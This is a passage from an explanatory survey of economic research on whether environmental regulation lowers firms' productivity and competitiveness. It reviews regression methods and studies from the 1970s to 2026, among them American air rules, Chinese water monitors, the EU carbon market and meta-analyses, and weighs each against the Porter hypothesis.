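log(productivity)ᵢₜ = β × (abatement cost ÷ total cost)ᵢₜ + γ × (other influences)ᵢₜ + αᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

The subscript i stands for a plant or industry and t for a year. Productivity means total factor productivity. The coefficient γ adjusts for other measured influences, such as the scale of production. The fixed effect αᵢ is a separate constant for each plant or industry that captures everything about it that stays the same over time. Similarly, μₜ is a separate constant for each year that captures whatever affects all plants or industries equally, so that a recession is not mistaken for the effect of a rule. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the variation that remains unexplained.

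The dispute is about β. Suppose a plant devotes 2% of its total cost to pollution control. If that money produces nothing for sale and leaves the rest of the plant unchanged, productivity will be about 2% lower, which means that β is −1. Other values have other meanings:

| Value of β | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | The rule costs more than the firm records, for example because it takes up managers' time |
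| −1 | The recorded cost is the whole loss |
| Between −1 and 0 | Innovation offsets cover part of the cost |
| Above 0 | Innovation offsets exceed the cost, as the strong version predicts |

A negative β is therefore evidence against the strong version, but it does not show that offsets are absent.

Researchers who study innovation or trade use a different outcome variable. If the outcome is research spending, and both it and abatement cost enter as logarithms, β is the percentage change in research spending associated with a 1% rise in abatement cost. In a trade equation the outcome is often the change in an industry's net exports, meaning exports minus imports. A negative β then means that net exports tended to do worse in industries whose abatement costs rose more. In every case β measures an association, which equals the effect of the rule only if nothing left in εᵢₜ rises or falls with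 abatement cost.

### Power plants and the productivity slowdown

Gollop and Roberts (1983), in *Environmental regulations and productivity growth*, studied American companies that generated electricity from fossil fuels between 1973 and 1979 under limits on sulphur dioxide. They measured regulation at each company by the severity of its emission standard, how far officials enforced it, and how much the company would have emitted without it, rather than by reported spending. They found that the limits reduced productivity growth at the constrained companies by 0.59 percentage points a year. Over six years, that would leave a company about 3.5% less productive than it would have been without the limits.

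Most of the extra cost came from buying fuel with less sulphur. A company that switches fuel complies without inventing anything and pays the higher price every year, so this result is close to what the older view predicts. The result is weaker evidence about competition, because most American power companies at the time had a local monopoly and could not lose their customers to an unregulated rival.

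Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) reviewed this result alongside others in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, a survey of more than a hundred studies that addressed largely different questions. Across broad groups of industries, environmental rules accounted for an estimated 8% to 16% of the slowdown in productivity growth. The estimated share was about 10% for chemicals, 30% for paper and 44% for the power companies that Gollop and Roberts studied. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that regulation was not the main cause of the slowdown.

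Nearly all these estimates concern American rules of the kind Porter thought badly designed. Many of the rules exempted older plants, which discouraged companies from building new, more efficient ones. According to Ambec and colleagues, a 1993 study found that air pollution rules had significantly raised the age of equipment at American power companies. Rules that demanded the best available technology also discouraged innovation, because a firm that found a cheaper way to cut pollution could expect officials to tighten its limit. The estimates are good evidence of what American rules cost in the 1970s, but weaker evidence of what better rules would have cost.

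The productivity figures count the labour and equipment that a plant uses to clean up, but not the cleaner air or water. The World Resources Institute's *Has environmental protection really reduced productivity growth?* argued that this omission understated private industry's productivity gains over two decades by a third. American pulp and paper mills, for instance, were making seven times as much paper per ton of water pollution as before the Clean Water Act. The objection is sound if the question is whether society gets more from its resources, but it is less relevant to competitiveness, because a paper mill cannot charge its customers for a cleaner river.

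### Problems with the cost figures

Researchers on American manufacturing usually took abatement costs from a Census Bureau survey, known as PACE, in which managers compared their spending with what it would have been without environmental rules. This is the right comparison, but managers may not know what they would have spent, since even without a rule a plant might control some pollution to avoid lawsuits or stay on good terms with its neighbours.

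The cost of a filter on the end of a pipe is easy to report. It is harder to report the cost of pollution control when a plant replaces a boiler with one that is both cleaner and more efficient, an example Berman and Bui (1998) give in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*. The manager must decide how much of the price to count as pollution control. Porter expected the largest offsets to come from this sort of investment, so the cost figures are least reliable for the investments that matter most to his hypothesis. Some costs also go unrecorded. Two refineries that Berman and Bui visited had reduced air pollution by buying better and more expensive crude oil, and neither had reported the extra expense as an abatement cost.

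Random errors in the cost figures push the estimate of β towards zero. If half the variation in reported costs is error, the estimate will be only about half the true value. The true loss may therefore be larger than the measured one. The usual estimates of compliance cost also omit the loss when a firm shuts a plant to avoid installing the expensive equipment a rule requires.

Plant age can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An old plant is often expensive to clean up and would be less productive than a modern one under any rule. A researcher who compares the two may blame regulation for the effects of age. A fixed effect removes the constant part of this difference, but not the part that grows as the old plant falls further behind.

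Plants also differ in how much it costs them to reduce pollution, and Berman and Bui point out that those with the lowest costs may do so voluntarily. These plants' spending then appears in the data alongside good productivity. A researcher who attributes that spending to regulation will underestimate what a rule costs a plant that complies only because it must.

### Refineries in Los Angeles

Berman and Bui avoided some of these problems by counting the rules themselves. They identified 11 rules affecting oil refineries that were set by the Los Angeles area's air pollution authority, which had some of the strictest limits in the United States. They then compared the refineries there with refineries elsewhere, which those rules did not cover. When a refinery first had to comply with a new rule, it invested about $3 million in pollution-control equipment on average. When the authority tightened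 an existing rule, the refinery invested about $5 million more.

To measure productivity, they used census records of the physical quantities of crude oil, petrol and other materials that each refinery bought and sold. They valued these quantities at the same prices everywhere, so that a refinery with access to cheap crude would not appear more efficient. A productivity figure of 1.10 means a refinery produced $1.10 of output for each dollar of inputs.

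| | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles refineries | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| All US refineries | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Gap | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Most of the major rules took effect between 1986 and 1992. From 1987 to 1992, refinery productivity rose by 3 points in Los Angeles and fell by 2 points nationally. Engineers and managers told Berman and Bui that the rules had led them to redesign their processes. Some refineries, for example, had begun to generate electricity from waste gases.

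The estimated gain of 5 points has a standard error of 7, so chance alone could easily produce it. The refineries' abatement spending came to about 2% of their output, so they should have lost about 2 points if all of it had been wasted. The estimate is 7 points above that, which is only one standard error. The figures are therefore compatible with a large gain and also with all of the spending having been wasted.

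Berman and Bui reply, correctly, that their data for 1982 and 1992 cover nearly every American refinery, so sampling error cannot explain the change between those years. But this does not show that the rules caused it. The gap in 1992 was the same as in 1977. The Los Angeles refineries had fallen behind mainly before the rules, so the later gain may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

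Reviewers have sometimes overstated this study's findings. The Los Angeles refineries were still slightly less productive than the national average in 1992, but Ambec and colleagues write that they had significantly higher productivity than other American refineries. The abstract of the published version, *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (2001), concludes more cautiously that abatement figures "may grossly overstate the economic cost" of regulation. A later Census Bureau working paper, *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, used another method and found that pollution control had substantially reduced productivity at American refineries and paper mills between 1974 and 2000.

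If the new processes were more productive, refineries elsewhere should have copied them. Berman and Bui suggest that other refineries were waiting to see whether their own regulators would demand the equipment and whether it worked. They also note that refineries mostly sell to a local market, where their competitors face the same rules, so a refinery in Los Angeles could make an expensive investment without losing customers to a rival that had not. This makes the refineries a poor test of one-sided constraints, because they might have lost few sales even if the rules had raised their costs.

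Their earlier paper, *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand* (Berman and Bui, 1997), found no evidence that the air rules had reduced employment in the same region. Berman and Bui thought the rules had probably increased it slightly, but more jobs are not a sign of higher productivity.

### Research spending and patents

The weak version of the hypothesis is about innovation, so it needs a different test. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, made the best-known early attempt, with data on American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. Their equation for research and development (R&D) was:

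log(R&D)ᵢₜ = β₁ log(value added)ᵢₜ + β₂ log(government R&D)ᵢₜ + β₃ log(abatement cost)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials it bought. Its coefficient, β₁, adjusts for larger industries doing more research. β₂ adjusts for government support, which may attract private research. The coefficient of interest, β₃, relates research in one year to spending on pollution-control equipment the year before.

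Without fixed effects, β₃ was about −0.12, which suggests that regulation discourages research. With a fixed effect for each industry, it was +0.15. The sign changed mostly because industries that do a lot of research, such as electronics, tend to spend little on pollution control, while industries such as lumber do the reverse. Within an industry over time, Jaffe and Palmer found that a 1% rise in abatement costs went with a 0.15% rise in research spending the next year. At that rate, an industry whose abatement costs doubled would spend about 11% more on research.

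The average concealed large differences between industries. The researchers estimated a separate coefficient for each of 24 industries, using either the previous year's costs or an average of the previous five years' costs. A third of the industries had a clearly positive coefficient by both measures, and only fabricated metal products had a clearly negative one by both.

They found no effect on patents; the coefficient on abatement cost was close to zero. They controlled for the number of American patents that foreign companies obtained in the same industry, so they were testing whether American companies were becoming more inventive relative to foreign ones. They also looked separately at industries that mostly patent new processes, where Porter's argument might apply best, and the result was the same.

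Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the additional research was a creative response to regulation or an expensive diversion from other projects. The lack of additional patents is consistent with a diversion, but also with research that made compliance cheaper without producing anything patentable. Their data may also have placed some inventions in the wrong industry. For example, the patent office would probably credit a car maker's patent on an electronic controller to the electronics industry.

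Total patent counts are also a poor test of the weak version, which concerns only the innovation a rule targets. Researchers who counted only environmental patents got clearer results. An unpublished 1993 study by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody, which Jaffe and Palmer cite, found that these patents rose one to two years after compliance costs did. Ambec and colleagues list several later studies that also found a positive link between environmental rules and environmental patents. By 2011 the weak version had much better support than the strong one.

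### Losses first, gains later

Innovation takes time, but most early studies of productivity compared a year's abatement costs with the same year's productivity. If a firm buys equipment in one year and learns to use it profitably over the next three, that comparison includes the expense but not the benefit.

Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse (2001), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, a paper they published in its final form in 2008, tested this idea on 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec between 1985 and 1994. They let productivity growth depend on current and past changes in pollution-control investment:

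productivity growthᵢₜ = β₀ΔEᵢ,ₜ + β₁ΔEᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ΔEᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + β₃ΔEᵢ,ₜ₋₃ + other influences

E is the share of a sector's total cost that goes into pollution-control equipment, and ΔE is the change in that share from the year before. β₀ is the effect of a change in the year it happens, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the effects one, two and three years later. In the main estimate, the four coefficients were −2.63, +0.41, +3.27 and +3.29. The table shows the implied effects if the share rises by one percentage point and stays there.

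| Time since the rise | Effect on that year's growth, in points | Total effect on productivity so far, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | −2.63 | −2.63 |
| One year | +0.41 | −2.22 |
| Two years | +3.27 | +1.05 |
| Three years | +3.29 | +4.34 |

A rise of one percentage point would be very large for these sectors, where changes of about a quarter of a point were more typical, so the usual effects were proportionally smaller. The order of the effects is the important result. Regulation appeared to harm productivity in the first year but help it after three years, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on how long they waited.

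The pattern fits Porter's argument, but the evidence has weaknesses. Lanoie and colleagues had only 102 observations, six years for each sector, to estimate four effects and many other coefficients. They also did not observe innovation, so the later gains could have another source. For instance, a company may replace its main machinery when it installs pollution equipment, lose output during the work, and then gain from the new machines rather than from the pollution spending.

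The results for separate groups of sectors supported Porter only in part. The ten more polluting sectors lost productivity in the first two years and did not recover it, while the cleaner sectors lost productivity at first and gained later. Porter described pollution as waste, which implies that the dirtiest sectors should have had the most savings to find. Sectors that faced more foreign competition also had an early loss and a later gain, while less exposed sectors showed no clear effect. Lanoie and colleagues took this as a sign that competition pushes firms to turn a constraint to their advantage.

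This is one of the more encouraging findings for firms with unregulated rivals, but the estimates are of productivity, not sales. By these estimates, a sector is less productive for two years before it moves ahead. A firm whose customers can easily switch to a rival may lose them before it benefits.

### Three equations for 4,000 firms

Most of these studies tested one link in Porter's argument at a time. A study might find that rules lead to research, or that rules lower productivity, without showing whether the research reduced the loss in productivity. Lanoie and Ambec, with Jérémy Laurent-Lucchetti and Nick Johnstone, tested the whole chain in a 2011 paper, using an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of about 4,000 firms in seven industrialised countries.

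As Ambec and colleagues describe it, the paper had one equation for environmental innovation, one for environmental performance and one for business performance. The two equations that matter for competitiveness have this basic form:

environmental innovation = a × stringency + other influences

business performance = b × predicted innovation + c × stringency + other influences

The coefficient a measures how much more firms innovate under stricter rules, b measures how that innovation affects business performance, and c measures the rules' effect on business performance other than through innovation. The net effect of a stricter rule on business performance is a × b + c. The remaining equation is for environmental performance, which the rules are meant to improve but which does not enter this sum.

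The second equation uses the innovation predicted by the first instead of the innovation firms reported. This method, called two-stage least squares, is necessary because profitable firms can afford more research, so a simple comparison would make innovation look more rewarding than it is.

Stricter rules were associated with more environmental innovation, so a was positive, and that innovation improved business performance, so b was positive. But c, the direct effect of the rules, was negative and larger than this gain. As a hypothetical example, if a stricter rule raised innovation by 10 units and each unit added $3,000 to profit, the offset would be $30,000. If the rule also cost the firm $50,000 directly, its net loss would be $20,000.

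The result is evidence for partial offsets and against the strong version, at least for the average firm in the survey.

The measure of stringency was the firms' own perception. Managers of a struggling company may well describe the rules it faces as severe, which would make the direct effect look worse than it was. A firm's rivals may also have faced similar rules, so the net loss in business performance does not show how many customers a firm loses when it alone must comply.

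### Trade and relocation

Trade data offer a more direct test of whether a country loses competitiveness when its rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Joseph Kalt's 1988 study, as Jaffe and colleagues report it, related changes in American net exports between 1967 and 1977 to changes in compliance costs across 78 types of industry. Higher costs were associated with lower net exports, but the relationship was not statistically significant. It was significant among manufacturing industries alone, and became stronger when Kalt left out chemicals.

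That last result weakens the case against regulation. If regulation hurt exports, chemical companies should have suffered most, because their abatement costs were among the highest, yet their exports did well. Since the negative effect grew when the researcher removed the chemical industry, it may have more to do with the other industries' circumstances than with their rules.

Other trade studies in the survey also found little effect. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger examined American imports from Mexico in 1987. A pollution haven effect should have been easy to see there, since Mexico was next door and had laxer rules. Differences in abatement cost between industries had a small and statistically insignificant effect, while the amount of labour an industry used mattered a great deal. James Tobey compared 23 countries and found that the strictness of their rules did not significantly affect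 net exports in any of five polluting industries. But he had to rely on a rough ranking of strictness, and a country can have strict laws that it does not enforce.

Polluting production did shift over the longer term. Between 1965 and 1988, North America's share of world exports of pollution-intensive goods fell from 21% to 14%, and Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4% to 8.4%. Industrialised countries still supplied most of these exports. Developing countries were building up their manufacturing for other reasons, so some of the shift would probably have happened even if all countries had had the same rules.

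Researchers had better data on where companies built plants within the United States. The economist Timothy Bartik found that a one-standard-deviation difference between states in the strictness of their environmental rules changed the rate of small-business startups by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Arik Levinson found that strictness made no difference to where most new plants went, but that large companies in polluting industries were somewhat sensitive to it when choosing sites for new branches. Jaffe and colleagues also mention a government survey showing that several furniture makers had moved from California to Mexico after the state tightened its rules on paints and solvents.

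These modest effects are not evidence of innovation offsets, because pollution control cost most companies little. In 1991 its yearly running cost averaged 0.62% of American manufacturers' sales, and only 1.8% in petroleum and coal products, the most heavily burdened industry. Companies were unlikely to abandon trained workers and nearby customers to save so little. The early trade studies therefore show that a small cost imposed on only one side causes small losses, but they don't test the effect of a large one.

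Counting the studies that found no effect can also mislead. Mulatu, Florax and Withagen, in *Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness*, a meta-analysis of trade studies, warn that this method can become less reliable as studies accumulate. Suppose that strict rules reduce exports, but each study has so little data that its chance of detecting the effect is only 30%. About 70 out of 100 studies will report no significant effect, and a reader who goes by the majority will confidently but wrongly conclude that the rules don't reduce exports.

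With better data, economists began to follow the same places or industries for many years and use fixed effects, as Jaffe and Palmer had done for research. In a 2004 review, Smita Brunnermeier and Arik Levinson found that such studies tended to detect a significant pollution haven effect of moderate size, whereas simple comparisons between places had mostly found none. Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor reached a similar view in a review the same year, but they saw little support for the stronger claim that freer trade sends polluting industry to countries with lax rules. However, Mulatu (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, still called the evidence inconclusive.

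Fixed effects do not solve the problem that governments adjust their rules to the condition of the industries they regulate. When the Netherlands introduced a carbon tax, several large energy users persuaded legislators that it would make the country less attractive to industry, and Mulatu, Florax and Withagen report that these users obtained at least a temporary exemption. If governments exempt the companies most likely to leave, the companies that pay the tax will mostly be those that would have stayed anyway. A researcher who studies them will find little relocation, even if a tax on everyone would have caused a great deal.

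## Natural experiments and pooled studies, 2012 to 2026

Comparisons between regulated and unregulated firms are biased when governments exempt the vulnerable ones. To avoid this bias, economists looked for rules that treated similar firms differently for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects, such as wind direction or the location of a water monitor.

### Comparing regulated firms with spared ones

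Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. They measure how much the regulated firms changed after the rule began, then subtract the change over the same years at similar firms that the rule spared:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (spared after − spared before)

Suppose an index of productivity rises from 100 to 103 at regulated plants and from 100 to 105 at spared ones. Someone who looked only at the regulated plants would see a gain of 3 points, but the comparison implies that the rule cost them 2. In a regression, the same calculation looks like this:

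log(productivity)ᵢₜ = β × (regulatedᵢ × afterₜ) + αᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

The term in brackets equals 1 for a regulated plant once the rule is in force and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects αᵢ and μₜ serve the same purpose as in the older equation, but this one omits abatement cost, so managers no longer have to guess how much of a new boiler counts as pollution control. If a refinery complies by buying more expensive crude oil and reports no abatement cost, the expense still lowers its measured productivity. Any savings from innovation raise measured productivity, so β is the net effect of costs and offsets. A β above zero would support the strong version of the Porter hypothesis.

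The method assumes that regulated and unregulated firms would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule began. The method also assumes that the rule doesn't affect the unregulated firms, which is often false when they compete with the regulated ones.

### American air rules

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, applied this approach to nearly 1.2 million yearly records from American factories between 1972 and 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government set limits for ozone, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and airborne particles. Each year a county either met or failed the limit for each pollutant. In a failing county, factories that emitted that pollutant faced closer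 inspection, and those that wanted to expand had to achieve the lowest possible emission rate whatever the cost. In counties that met the limit, factories faced milder rules and officials took cost into account.

The researchers could therefore compare polluting factories in failing counties with similar factories in cleaner counties, with cleaner industries in the same county, and with the same factories in years when their county met the limit. A local recession would affect clean and dirty industries alike, so it would not look like an effect of the rules. Many counties also failed because of the weather. Wind carried ozone from the Ohio Valley into the north-eastern states, for instance, so a factory in those states could face strict rules because of pollution it had not caused.

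Regulated factories that stayed open became 2.6% less productive. With more detailed statistical controls, the estimated loss was 4.4%. Both figures compare strict rules with mild ones, so they exclude any productivity loss caused by the mild rules.

Greenstone and colleagues argued that 2.6% is probably too low. Some of the factories they counted as clean were probably regulated too, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups, and they couldn't correct for this. For most factories, the census also recorded revenue rather than units made, so a factory that raised its prices appeared to produce more. For ready-mixed concrete, the census recorded both revenue and cubic yards. Measured by revenue, concrete plants under strict rules seemed to lose only 0.6% of their productivity. But their prices had risen by 2.7%, and they were making 3.3% less concrete from the same inputs, although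 this last estimate could be due to chance. Across all manufacturing, prices rose by about 0.35% for each 1% fall in productivity. Measured productivity therefore fell by only 65% of the true loss, so a measured loss of 2.6% implies a true loss of 2.6 ÷ 0.65, or 4.0%.

Finally, the worst-affected factories may have closed and dropped out of the data. Strict rules raised the yearly chance of closure by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 3.7%. After correcting for both prices and closures, the estimated loss is 4.8%, or about $21 billion of output a year. That equals 8.8% of the sector's profits, but the factories lost less profit than that because customers paid part of the cost through higher prices. Concrete plants could raise their prices because concrete is expensive to transport and their local rivals faced the same rules. A factory whose rivals were exempt would find it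 harder to raise prices.

The timing of the losses also counts against Porter. In Quebec, Lanoie and colleagues had found early losses followed by gains. Among American factories old enough for the comparison, the loss from a year of strict regulation was 1.7% counting only that year and 3.1% counting the next two as well. Three years may be too short for a major redesign, but the American sample is far larger than Quebec's 102 observations and shows no sign of recovery.

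The effect varied widely by industry. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity and nonferrous metal producers lost 6.3%, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. Strict carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise productivity by 1.5% to 2%, which Greenstone and colleagues saw as some evidence for the Porter hypothesis. But the gain came from oil refineries, which lost about as much under the sulphur dioxide rules and so were no better off overall.

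Because these rules often required specific equipment, the losses are not a test of the flexible design that Porter recommended.

### Where the lost production went

Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, measured how much production moved from regulated factories to spared ones under the same American law. They followed factories for twenty years and treated 274 counties as regulated because their air had exceeded the limit for particles in the early 1970s.

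Employment at regulated factories fell by 26% relative to spared factories, and sales fell by 30%. Much of the decline came from closures by companies that owned several factories. These companies also expanded at their factories in spared counties, and spared counties near regulated ones gained jobs.

To separate the losses from the gains, the researchers built a model of trade between American counties. In the model, about 60% of the relative fall in employment came from job losses in regulated places and about 40% from growth elsewhere. If the gap is 25%, regulated places lost roughly 15 points and other places gained 10. The loss was therefore large, but only about 60% of what a simple comparison suggests.

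In the model, a 3.5% fall in local productivity is also enough to produce the whole employment gap. A place with a small disadvantage can therefore lose a large share of its production if buyers and owners can easily go elsewhere. This is the best evidence in this literature for the race argument. The early trade studies found that small costs caused small losses, but production moves much more easily between American counties than abroad. Curtis and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper bound for pollution haven effects between countries.

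Regulation can also hurt a place more than it hurts the companies that operate there. When an owner closes a factory in Ohio and expands one in Tennessee, Ohio loses the jobs but the company may keep its customers. Companies with several factories made about 80% of the output in these industries, so the owners of regulated factories often gained elsewhere what those factories lost.

### Chinese water monitors

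The largest losses in any of these studies come from China. In 2003 the central government began using readings from several hundred water monitors to decide which local officials to promote. A monitor detects only pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so officials had a strong reason to clean up factories just upstream and almost no reason to clean up those just downstream.

He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, used this accident of geography to compare 17,726 firms around 161 monitors between 2000 and 2007. Their method, known as regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden jump at a boundary. In simplified form, the equation is:

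log(productivity)ᵢ = a × downstreamᵢ + b × distanceᵢ + c × (downstreamᵢ × distanceᵢ) + other influences

Distance is negative upstream and positive downstream. The coefficients b and c let productivity change gradually along the river, at a different rate on each side of the monitor. The coefficient a measures the jump in productivity at the monitor. Two factories a few hundred metres apart should have similar workers, roads and customers, so a jump there is probably due to the rule.

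Polluting firms just upstream were at least 24% less productive than those just downstream. When He and colleagues followed the same firms before and after 2003, the loss was 19%. Several other findings make it hard to blame anything but the officials' incentives:

- There was no gap in industries that do not pollute water, and none in any industry before 2003.
- The gap was large where the city's leader was young enough to win promotion, and small and statistically insignificant where the leader was too old.
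- It was larger around automatic monitors, whose readings officials could not easily falsify.
- It disappeared more than about five kilometres upstream, because pollution from there mostly dissipates before it reaches the monitor.

Production moving downstream does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers replaced the downstream firms in the comparison with similar firms far from any monitor, and found no sign that the downstream firms had gained at the regulated firms' expense.

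Local governments threatened polluters with shutdown unless they bought treatment equipment and changed their processes. Upstream firms had on average one more wastewater treatment system than downstream firms, ran for about 200 fewer hours a year and discharged 52% to 57% less organic pollution. The burden fell mainly on private firms and on those with at least 50 employees. State-owned firms, which have more bargaining power with officials, showed no significant loss, though the data included few of them.

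The 24% fall in productivity put the regulated firms about two years behind their neighbours, because productivity in Chinese manufacturing was growing by more than 11% a year. The loss came mainly from acquiring equipment that made nothing for sale. The regulated firms' profits and the value they added to materials appeared lower than those of downstream firms, but the differences were too imprecise to rule out chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that the rule made firms less efficient, but it does not reliably show whether they lost business.

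### The European carbon market

The European Union took a different approach in 2005 with its carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, which covers about 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. Each plant must surrender a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Plants can buy and sell permits, so each can either cut its emissions in any way it likes or buy permits to keep emitting. This is close to the regulation that Porter and van der Linde recommended.

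The EU exempted small plants to limit paperwork. A glassworks, for example, is in the system only if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two firms of the same size can therefore face different rules because one owns a plant just above the threshold.

*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these thresholds to test the weak version of the hypothesis. It matched 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar ages, sales and patent records before 2005. From 2005 to 2009 the matched regulated firms filed 316 patents for low-carbon technology. The paper estimates that the carbon market led to 84 of these, an increase of 36.2% over the 232 the firms would have filed without it.

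The researchers had no good match for about 2,100 other regulated firms, which held most of the group's low-carbon patents. If the carbon market had the same effect on these firms, it added 183 patents in total. That is an increase of only 9.1%, because one or two extra patents are a smaller proportional gain for firms that already file many. It is also less than 1% of all the low-carbon patents filed at the European Patent Office in those years. If the researchers had compared all regulated firms with all others, without matching, they would have attributed 585 patents to the carbon market, more than three times as many, because the regulated firms were unusually inventive before the market began.

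Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether regulation leads to more research or only diverts it from other projects. In Europe, patents for other technologies rose by 1.9% at the matched firms, so low-carbon research does not seem to have displaced other inventions. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis, though the extra patents may never earn the firms anything.

In *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2022) used data from plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom to estimate that the carbon market reduced emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. Across 31 countries, regulated firms' revenue rose by 15% and their fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, by 8%, relative to similar unregulated firms. The researchers found no significant effect on profits or employment.

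Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the Porter hypothesis. The results contradict the claim that a one-sided constraint always weakens the firms it binds, but they don't establish that innovation offset the cost of complying, because firms had received many of their permits free. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, electricity and heat producers were among those that gained most, probably because they passed the carbon price on to customers while holding free permits.

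A hypothetical power company emits 100,000 tonnes a year, receives 90,000 free permits and buys the other 10,000 at €10 each, for a total of €100,000. If the carbon price raises the market price of electricity enough to cover €10 for every tonne it emits, the company's revenue rises by €1 million. It gains €900,000 at its customers' expense, without inventing anything.

Firms outside the carbon market also buy electricity, so the market may have raised their costs too, which would make the regulated firms look better in comparison. Even so, the OECD reports that the modest carbon price did not hurt revenue, jobs or profits in any individual sector.

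### Why the Chinese losses were larger

The Chinese and European results seem to contradict each other, but the rules differed in almost every respect that matters.

| Rule | What firms had to do | Estimated effect on regulated firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese water rule | Install treatment equipment and change processes under threat of shutdown | Productivity 19% to 24% lower, or slightly more |
| American air rules | Meet strict limits, often with specified equipment | Productivity 2.6% to 4.8% lower |
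| European carbon market | Hold a permit for each tonne, with many permits free | Revenue 15% higher, with no significant change in profits or jobs |

The most important difference is probably how much pollution firms had to remove. Chinese firms just upstream of a monitor cut their organic pollution by more than half, while European plants cut their carbon emissions by about a tenth. Each 10% cut in organic pollution lowered productivity by between 2.1% and 3.8%, according to calculations by He and colleagues. A cut as small as Europe's would therefore have lowered Chinese productivity by about 2% to 4%, similar to the American loss. The comparison is rough because carbon dioxide and organic waste are not equally expensive to remove.

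It also matters whether firms can choose how to comply. A European plant could buy permits from one that could cut emissions more cheaply, but a Chinese factory upstream of a monitor couldn't pay a factory elsewhere to cut pollution instead, because the official needed that stretch of river to improve. European firms also faced a low carbon price, around €10 a tonne for much of the period, and plants with more free permits than they needed did not significantly reduce their emissions. The OECD warns that a much higher price might affect firms differently.

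The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Regulated firms in both places ended up with more equipment. In the Chinese study, this lowers total factor productivity because the equipment is an input that adds nothing to output. In the European study, it appears as an 8% increase in fixed assets, which looks like growth. The European study did not estimate total factor productivity, and the OECD notes that other researchers who estimated it for the carbon market found both gains and losses.

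China's economy or government alone can't explain the difference, because another Chinese rule cost firms much less. *Evaluating Air Pollution Regulation* (Viard, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied air pollution rules that applied to 113 Chinese cities from 2003 but not to 225 others. The usual comparison of the two groups gave a productivity loss of 3.75%. But cleaner air makes workers healthier and more productive, which hides part of the rules' cost. The paper therefore also compared firms within ten kilometres of each other on either side of a city's boundary, which had the same air but faced different rules, and found a loss of 6.40%.

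The gain of up to 2% in the earlier American results under the carbon monoxide rules could therefore be due to healthier workers. Viard and colleagues point out that this gain would not support the Porter hypothesis if the health benefit were larger. Cleaner air also gives a regulated firm no advantage over its neighbours, because their workers breathe it too.

### Which firms gain

Some firms and industries do better than average under strict rules, and economists have looked for what they have in common. Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer (2017), in *Environmental policies and productivity growth*, compared industries and firms across OECD countries as environmental policy tightened. They found that productivity growth increased only in the most productive firms, those closest to the technological frontier, and slowed in the least productive third.

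A leading firm may gain from a strict rule because it is more likely to have engineers who can redesign a process, and it may already own the cleaner technology that the rule requires. It may also gain because the rule weakens its less efficient competitors. The finding suggests that a strict rule may widen a leading firm's advantage over rivals that are also bound by it, but it provides little evidence about a leading firm whose weaker rivals are exempt.

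Benatti and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*. They found no general support for the Porter hypothesis, and tighter policy reduced productivity growth more at heavily polluting firms than at cleaner ones. Among the heavy polluters, large firms did better than small ones, which the researchers attributed to easier access to finance and greater capacity to innovate. In both studies, the firms that cope best have resources to spare, although large firms are not necessarily highly productive.

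More recent data from the European Union fit this pattern of unequal effects. *Environmental policies and firm productivity* (Deixelberger, 2026) followed firms from 2013 to 2022 and found small average effects that were often statistically insignificant. Industries that use many inputs and are heavily exposed to regulation tended to lose productivity, while less exposed and more flexible industries tended to gain. A small average effect can therefore combine losses in some industries with gains in others. But gains in industries with little exposure to a rule are weak evidence that strict rules offset their own compliance costs.

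All these studies compare firms under national policies of varying stringency, so they are less reliable than comparisons of firms on either side of a threshold or a river monitor. Governments often change environmental policy when economic conditions are also changing. Deixelberger found that the average estimates were highly sensitive to those conditions, so some apparent effects of regulation may be effects of a boom or a recession.

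### Two thousand estimates

Because results conflicted, researchers turned to meta-analysis, which pools estimates from many studies. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on productivity or competitiveness. Estimates were most likely to be statistically insignificant, both for firms and industries and for regions and countries, but positive estimates were more likely for regions and countries.

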